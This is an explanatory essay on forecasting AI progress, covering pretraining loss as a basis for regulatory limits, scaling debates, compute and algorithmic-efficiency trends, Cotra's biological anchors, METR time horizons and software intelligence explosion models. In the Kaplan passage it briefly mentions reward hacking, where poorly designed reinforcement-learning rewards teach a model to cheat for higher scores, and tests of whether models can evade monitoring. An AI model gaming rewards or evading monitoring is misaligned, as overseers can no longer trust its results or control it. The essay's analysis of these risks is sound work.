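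His post names several weaknesses of the measure. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their losses aren't directly comparable. No one cares about token prediction in itself. Reasoning greatly improves what a model can do but doesn't change its loss. And as the loss nears its unknown floor, progress will seem to slow, even though each small improvement may bring a larger jump in ability.

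Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. In his best example, shown in the table above, a limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. IT之家 reports two more objections from his post. Developers could manipulate the loss figure once a rule depended on it, and a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat for higher scores. He would rather combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

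The two positions are closer than the headlines suggested, as Pachocki had already asked for other measurements alongside loss. He and Mowshowitz disagree more about where new abilities come from. Pachocki treats pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and later training as a way of drawing it out. As evidence, he says that OpenAI had posed open mathematical problems to its models for over a year, but groundbreaking results began only with the model at 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts this account but not the inference, since everything else about the models was improving as well. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 shows how much a model can improve while its loss stays the same, though the same reinforcement learning might not have achieved much on GPT-2.

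### Whether known methods are enough

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known argument that the period of progress through scaling is over. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he divided recent history into an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research with very big computers. He said companies liked pretraining because its returns were predictable, but the supply of text is finite. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. His more fundamental objection was that models generalise far worse than people. He gave the example of a model that does very well on tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduces a second one, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

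Much of the evidence since then supports his view of the recipe. OpenAI's loss hardly changed for years, the gains of 2024 and 2025 came from a different stage of training, and Anthropic credits better algorithms for much of the later progress. But he also expected that closing the gap with people would take a new principle of learning, and no company has announced one. As far as outsiders can tell, the advances of 2026 came from improved versions of pretraining and reinforcement learning. His doubt about a hundredfold increase remains untested, because nobody has reported a run of that size.

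Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong thing to scale. He argues that if a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, independently of the others, the probability that it writes n tokens without going wrong is (1 − e)^n. With e at 1% and n at 1,000, that is about 0.004%, so long answers should nearly always fail. But reasoning models succeed more often when they write thousands of tokens. Their errors aren't independent, and they can notice a mistake and go back. LeCun also argues that text contains too little about the physical world, and that machines should learn to predict the consequences of actions from video and other sensory data. Success at mathematics and programming isn't evidence for or against this second argument.

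Pachocki and Amodei take the opposite view. Pachocki thinks that AI systems could bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, comparable to what his company saw in mathematics. The distinction between scaling and research matters less to them than to Sutskever, because they expect scaled-up models to do the research. The mathematical results give this view some support, since few sceptics expected them from language models. But mathematics is also the field best suited to current methods, because its answers can often be checked and it doesn't need expensive experiments. Pachocki notes that deep learning research relies more on experiments.

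Data from ordinary work suggest slower progress than benchmarks do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's measurements would have predicted. Naam blames the benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Developers can also run reinforcement learning most easily on these tasks, so models may improve fastest on the kinds of task used to measure them. The straight line on WeirdML and Sutskever's complaint about the returning bug both fit this explanation.

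Naam had little data from Anthropic, which publishes less of this kind, and growth has continued, though more slowly than forecast. The gap would close if developers found ways to reward good work that no program can mark. Tillman expects something similar, with longer thinking starting to improve results in new fields as models learn to recognise small differences in quality. The two camps disagree about whether that takes a new idea or only more practice with the present methods.

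## Forecasting further gains from growth in compute

A compute-based forecast needs three estimates: how much compute developers will use, how much improvements in methods will multiply its effect, and what the resulting systems will be able to do. Forecasters have made large errors in all three. The first two combine into effective compute. If training compute grows 4-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or about 1,700-fold in three years. If compute only doubles each year and methods improve at the same rate as before, the three-year increase is about 220-fold. The third estimate translates that increase into something people care about, such as the length of the tasks a system can finish.

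### The 2018 trend

OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than an 11-fold increase each year. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years. OpenAI listed reasons why the faster trend might stop, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon.

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program in the analysis's title, appeared in October 2017. OpenAI put its compute at 300,000 times AlexNet's, or roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days. A later estimate, by Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2,300 petaflop/s-days. Starting from a round 2,000, the trend gives a prediction for GPT-3, which came out 31 months later:

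31 / 3.4 = 9.1 doublings

2^9.1 ≈ 550

2,000 × 550 = 1.1 million petaflop/s-days

GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the extrapolation was about 300 times too high. Lyzhov counted around ten doublings in the compute used for the largest training run between 2015 and 2018, and less than one between 2018 and 2021. He estimated that staying on the trend line in 2021 would have taken about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. His gap of 100 times is smaller than the 300 times calculated above, even though it is for a later date, probably because he read it off a graph. On either figure, the trend had broken at about the time OpenAI published it.

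The estimates behind such trends are shaky, and those for DeepMind's AlphaStar differ by up to a factor of 40. A reader commenting on Lyzhov's post mentioned an earlier calculation of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, high enough to roughly continue the trend. Lyzhov's own figure was about 2 × 10^23, which another reader corrected to 6 × 10^22.

The 2018 analysis explains why the trend couldn't last. Until 2014, most researchers trained on one to eight graphics chips. By 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, and after that new techniques allowed many more. Compute can grow very fast while a field moves from a few chips to thousands, because the early runs cost so little. Once a run takes up a large part of a company's budget, another tenfold increase in compute requires nearly ten times the money.

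Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at this rate would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI thought the largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars, and put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. Suppose the hardware for the largest run cost $5 million, and chips delivered 30% more computation per dollar each year, the rate that Barnett (2025) cites in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. To stay on the trend, the hardware cost would have had to grow almost 9-fold a year. It would have reached $1 trillion by the end of 2023, in less than six years, although OpenAI had described the absolute limits as "far away".

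### Growth since GPT-3

The largest training runs began to grow quickly again after 2020, though more slowly than before 2018. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 64 times as much compute as GPT-3. The two models came out 34 months apart, so compute grew about 4.3-fold a year. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found similar growth of 4- to 5-fold a year for the most advanced models. At that rate, compute doubles every five to six months.

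Anyone who extended the flat trend of 2018 to 2021 would therefore also have been wrong. In both cases, the forecaster would have assumed from a few years of data that developers' willingness to spend would keep changing in the same way. Lyzhov's readers did see that the pause might be temporary. One passed on Gwern's remark that disruptions to supply and demand had partly caused it.

Money is the easiest limit to calculate. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and computation per dollar improves 1.3-fold, spending has to grow about 3.5-fold a year. If a training run costs $1 billion today, its successor would cost over $40 billion in three years and about $500 billion in five. The largest computing companies now commit hundreds of billions of dollars a year across all their customers and products. Growth at the recent rate could therefore continue for a few years, but hardly for ten, unless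 chips get cheaper much faster or AI earns enormous revenue.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, into FLOP. The results show compute growing at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. OpenAI has good reason to revise these projections up or down as its revenue changes.

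A developer that wants ten times more compute has to order chips and arrange buildings and electricity well before the training run, and so before it knows how well its current model will sell. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI have argued that these lead times are getting longer and will slow the growth of compute.

A company's largest training run can grow faster than its stock of chips for a year or two. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, and Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their calculations that training takes only a tenth of research compute. Such a company could make its largest run several times bigger by running fewer experiments. It could also keep its largest run the same size while its total compute grew. This makes it hard to estimate a company's total compute from its largest run, or to predict the size of its next run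 from its chip orders.

Data could become a limit even if developers get enough chips. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, the amount of training text should grow with the square root of compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the text needed will slightly more than double each year and grow more than 40-fold in five years. Human writing doesn't accumulate that fast. Developers increasingly make up the difference with artificial data, which Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes as fairly effective in mathematics and programming. In those fields, a model can generate many problems and keep only the answers that pass a check. For work without such a check, according to the article, developers will probably need new methods that learn more from each example. If so, extra compute could keep improving models at mathematics for years after it stops helping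 much elsewhere.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to estimate when developers would build transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In the 2021 podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on AXRP, she defined this more precisely as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

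She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. She based this on several comparisons with biology, called "anchors", including the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood and the much larger amount that evolution needed to produce brains. She then estimated when someone could afford that much compute, given rising budgets, cheaper chips and methods that need less compute each year. This gave a probability for every year, with a median of about 2050.

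Scott Alexander looked back at the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). He credits Cotra with foreseeing the success of scaling and the boom that followed, and thinks most of the critics who attacked her assumptions then turned out to be wrong. But he no longer finds her forecast date plausible. He says current estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, except among people who expect today's approach to fail.

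By his account, Cotra's figures for spending and the price of compute were close, but she seriously underestimated progress in algorithms. She assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient a year. According to the retrospective, the actual figure was about 200%, a tripling each year.

| | Cotra's assumption | The retrospective's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in one year | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
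| Gain in five years | 3.7-fold | 243-fold |
| Gain in ten years | 14-fold | 59,000-fold |

After ten years, the two assumptions differ by a factor of about 4,300 in effective compute. A developer would have to grow training compute 4-fold a year for six years to make up the difference. Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, also from 2020, already supported a higher rate. It found that the compute needed to reach the same performance halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year.

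The size of the error depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. If methods have only doubled in efficiency each year, as the studies of pretraining by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han suggest, the gap after ten years is 74-fold instead of 4,300-fold. Nobody has yet been able to test the biological comparisons, because no one will know how much compute transformative AI takes until someone builds it. Cotra's third step could therefore be badly wrong in a direction that partly cancels the error in the second.

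In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). The abstract of her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives a probability of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her forecast changed mainly because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, she thought training on short tasks might be enough, and progress had been surprisingly fast.

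Those reasons mostly concern the link between compute and abilities. A commenter in Astral Codex Ten's follow-up discussion noticed that none of Cotra's updates simply raised the figure for algorithmic progress. The revision therefore moved the date in what now looks like the right direction but left the least accurate input largely unchanged. This can easily happen when a forecaster publishes a single date, because correcting one input can hide an error in another.

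### Faster research

Forecasters have since struggled with the related question of whether AI systems would speed up the improvement of methods. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) reported a pilot survey on whether effective compute would at some point before 2029 grow three times as fast as before. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on earlier questions) 8%.

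METR's November 2026 study put Anthropic's speed-up at about 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is less than the threefold acceleration in the survey, and it is based on one company's benchmark scores, so it doesn't settle the survey question. But the speed-up came sooner than specialists had expected. thezvi notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

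METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration (quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*). If both claims are right, a forecast that used training compute alone and assumed methods would improve at a steady rate would have been too low by about half.

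The claim covers only training compute, but Anthropic also uses compute for experiments and for running the AI systems that assist its researchers. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports that sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected that the redacted public version lacks rigour and that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its capabilities. Noahpinion summarises a similar argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that progress per year has sped up, but each unit of progress costs more than the last. A forecaster would therefore predict acceleration by extrapolating progress per year, but diminishing returns by extrapolating progress per dollar.

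METR's evidence on individual staff is even weaker. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were accurate and people's work were the main constraint, progress should have sped up by far more than a factor of 1.9. Either the employees overestimated the effect, or something else, such as compute for experiments, limits how fast the company can improve its models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed about some of this, and quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that AI is speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

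### From compute to the length of tasks

Even with a correct figure for effective compute, a forecaster couldn't work out what a model can do. Earlier sections described several cases where this inference failed, including GPT-3's sudden ability to add and the jump in ability from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. Epoch AI also found that on three of its four measures, the trend was best described by separate straight lines for ordinary models and reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, and nobody could have derived it from the line for ordinary models.

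Whitfill and colleagues made the most explicit attempt to connect compute to a practical ability. They used METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their argument goes in four steps:

1. The time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A.
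2. Researchers improve A by running experiments, which take compute too, and improvements may get harder to find as A rises.
3. If compute for experiments keeps growing at a steady rate, A settles into growing at a proportional rate.
4. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the growth of one is proportional to the growth of the other.

In symbols,

growth of Y = s × (growth of C + k × growth of E)

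where E is the compute used for experiments, k is how strongly experiments improve the methods, and s is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. All growth rates here are logarithmic, so going from 4-fold to 2-fold a year halves the rate.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated s by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same methods, so the differences between them should come from compute. The estimate was s = 0.454, which means that ten times the training compute with fixed methods makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long (10^0.454). They cite an estimate of about 0.95 for k at OpenAI. If both kinds of compute grow tenfold and the methods improve accordingly, the time horizon becomes 7.7 times as long (10^(0.454 × 1.95)). If compute grows 4-fold a year, the time horizon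 would grow 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.3-fold that a seven-month doubling time implies.

The agreement is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after correcting for how well each model's training text matched its size. But the points come from only two model families, and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The curve also seems to flatten for the largest models.

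### If compute slows down

On this model, slower compute growth delays progress in two ways, because developers train smaller models and run fewer experiments than they otherwise would. If compute growth fell from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every 7.

Whitfill and colleagues combined the model with OpenAI's projected spending and projected that AI systems would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At an 80% success rate, the one-month milestone would come seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones because projected compute grows fast until about 2028 and slowly after that, and only the easier milestones are reached before the slowdown.

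Adding human researchers to the model barely changes these dates, since halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Letting the curve flatten as compute grows has a much larger effect, raising the delay for a one-week time horizon from two years to seven.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the assumption that capabilities grow in step with compute. It argues that progress in 2024 and 2025 was about two years ahead of the earlier trend, even though compute grew no faster, because the early gains from reinforcement learning took little compute. The post concludes that capabilities depend less on compute than people had thought. Its writer's best guess was still that progress would slow in 2026 and 2027, presumably once those gains ran out. METR's findings on Anthropic suggest that the company's progress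 had not slowed by October 2026.

Gundlach and colleagues' results also bear on whether methods would keep improving with less compute. If the largest algorithmic gains only appear in large training runs, much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress should disappear when runs stop growing. Forethought reports that in Gundlach and colleagues' projections, the efficiency of methods rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling every seven months, with compute growing as it actually did. With every run held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, so a developer who already had Transformers and was stuck at 10^18 FLOP would have gained very little.

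Barnett, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a different method and was more sceptical of compute limits. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible under a limit set at the compute used to train GPT-2. The same was true of a limit of eight H100s, a type of AI chip that large companies buy by the tens of thousands. Nine of the 36 used almost no compute, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and researchers can confirm that the result is unchanged without training a whole model.

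| Innovation | What it does | Compute in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 FLOP |
| AdamW | Updates the parameters | 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Transformer | Sets the architecture | 4 × 10^19 FLOP |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention faster | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP |
| ZeRO | Divides memory among chips | Almost none, but needs many chips at once |

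Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His count may even overstate the effect of these limits, since researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

The count gives every innovation the same weight, though, regardless of how much its benefit depends on compute. By Barnett's figures, a small laboratory could have invented the Transformer. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so a limit on compute would still have prevented most of the benefit. Barnett's evidence is about finding improvements and Gundlach and colleagues' is about using them, so both can be right.

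Barnett also counts only the experiments in the original papers, leaving out failed attempts and the later, larger runs that convinced other developers to adopt an idea. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, written by a member of a University of Chicago team that surveyed the same kind of literature, found that the most important advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Among the innovations on Barnett's list that used a measurable amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would need 10^24 FLOP, about three times the total used to train GPT-3, and a limit set well below that would start to hold back innovation.

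These results matter for proposals to cap the size of training runs, some of which suggest a maximum of 10^24 FLOP. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year even under a cap, then after five years a developer who obeys it could match what today's methods can do with 240 times as much compute. If efficiency instead doubles every 13 months, the figure is about 25 times. Forethought therefore argues that a cap would remain effective for longer than its supporters have assumed, and that there is less need to restrict research too.

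It also gives the opposite argument, that each increase in scale may open up improvements nobody could have noticed before. If compute grew a great deal and then stopped growing, researchers might keep finding such improvements for years, so the slower past rate of progress at a fixed budget wouldn't be a reliable guide. The evidence doesn't favour either argument, because no one has held the size of the largest training runs constant for long enough to see what happens.

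### Progress from AI research alone

Whitfill and colleagues' model treats compute for experiments as the only constraint on research, so adding more or better researchers, human or artificial, has no effect. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own methods so quickly that progress accelerates with hardly any new chips.

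Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether Gundlach and colleagues' kind of result makes the scenario less likely. Many models of it depend on a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

When AI systems do the research, more efficient algorithms also increase the amount of research done. If r is above 1, each improvement adds enough research to make the next one come sooner, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the amount of research, and progress fades.

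Researchers have to estimate r from the past, when growing compute added to the advantage of scale-dependent algorithms every year. During a software intelligence explosion, compute would stay nearly constant and no longer add to that advantage, so estimates of r from the past are too high.

Davidson illustrates the size of the error with numbers that he invented for the purpose:

| | Measured at the new scale | Measured at the old scale |
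|---|---|---|
| Compute of the run with 2026 methods | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute that 2025 methods would need to match it | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Gain | 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold |

The left column shows how he guesses companies calculate their progress, by comparing this year's model with what last year's methods could have done. The right column removes the part of the gain that comes from scaling up. This reduces the logarithm of the gain by about a quarter, so r falls by about a quarter too. If r had seemed to be 2, it would really be about 1.5, which is still enough for an explosion. If it had seemed to be 1.2, it would really be about 0.9, which is too low for one.

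Davidson considers the effect small because he thinks companies compare their methods every few months, too short a time for growth in compute to inflate the figure much. If they instead compared today's methods with those of 2017, the distortion would be enormous, as the difference between 21,400-fold and 155-fold shows. His conclusion therefore depends on a guess about companies' internal practice, and he asks them to publish the measurements that would show whether it is right.

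Davidson's calculation also assumes that the 2026 methods already exist. Running them at the 2025 scale doesn't show whether anyone would have found them without larger experiments. Davidson raised this problem himself in an earlier discussion of the same ratio. Researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale as hardware grew, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scale to explore. For that reason, he lowered his estimate of r from about 3. A value that high would leave a comfortable margin after a correction of a quarter, but it came from judgement, not from the data he now wants companies to release.

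### Stating the inputs separately

A forecaster can avoid some of these errors by publishing each input with a range, instead of one date. The table below does this for three years, using rates from the sources above and Whitfill and colleagues' value of s:

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of training compute per year | 2-fold | 5-fold |
| Improvement in methods per year | 2-fold | 10-fold |
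| Effective compute after three years | 64 times today's | 125,000 times today's |
| Time horizon after three years | 7 times today's | 200 times today's |

A system that can now do tasks that take one working day would progress to tasks that take a little over a week in the slow case and about ten months in the fast one. Disagreement over methods contributes more to this wide range than compute does. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, slow growth in compute makes slow improvement in methods more likely, so the extreme cases are more likely than they would be if the two varied independently.

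The spending plans and chip orders of the largest developers would do the most to narrow the range for compute, and they become visible a year or more before the training runs. If OpenAI's spending keeps growing at the historical rate after 2028, the first step in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of a slowdown will be wrong. If developers disclose that their largest models still take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the recent growth rate of 4- to 5-fold a year is already out of date.

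The best evidence about methods would come from the test suggested in the previous section, in which a company trains one of its old designs with a current budget. If the company also trained its new design at the old scale, it would supply the comparison Davidson asks for. Outsiders can get weaker evidence by checking whether companies whose compute has grown little keep up with those whose compute has grown a lot, without copying the outputs of their models.

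Testing how effective compute relates to abilities requires tasks that developers haven't trained for. A forecaster should write down in advance the score expected from a given increase in effective compute on new tasks, including some that can't be graded automatically, and then compare it with the actual score. If time horizons on these tasks fall behind those on programming problems while effective compute keeps rising, s is smaller for ordinary work than the estimate of 0.454 from Llama and Qwen suggests.
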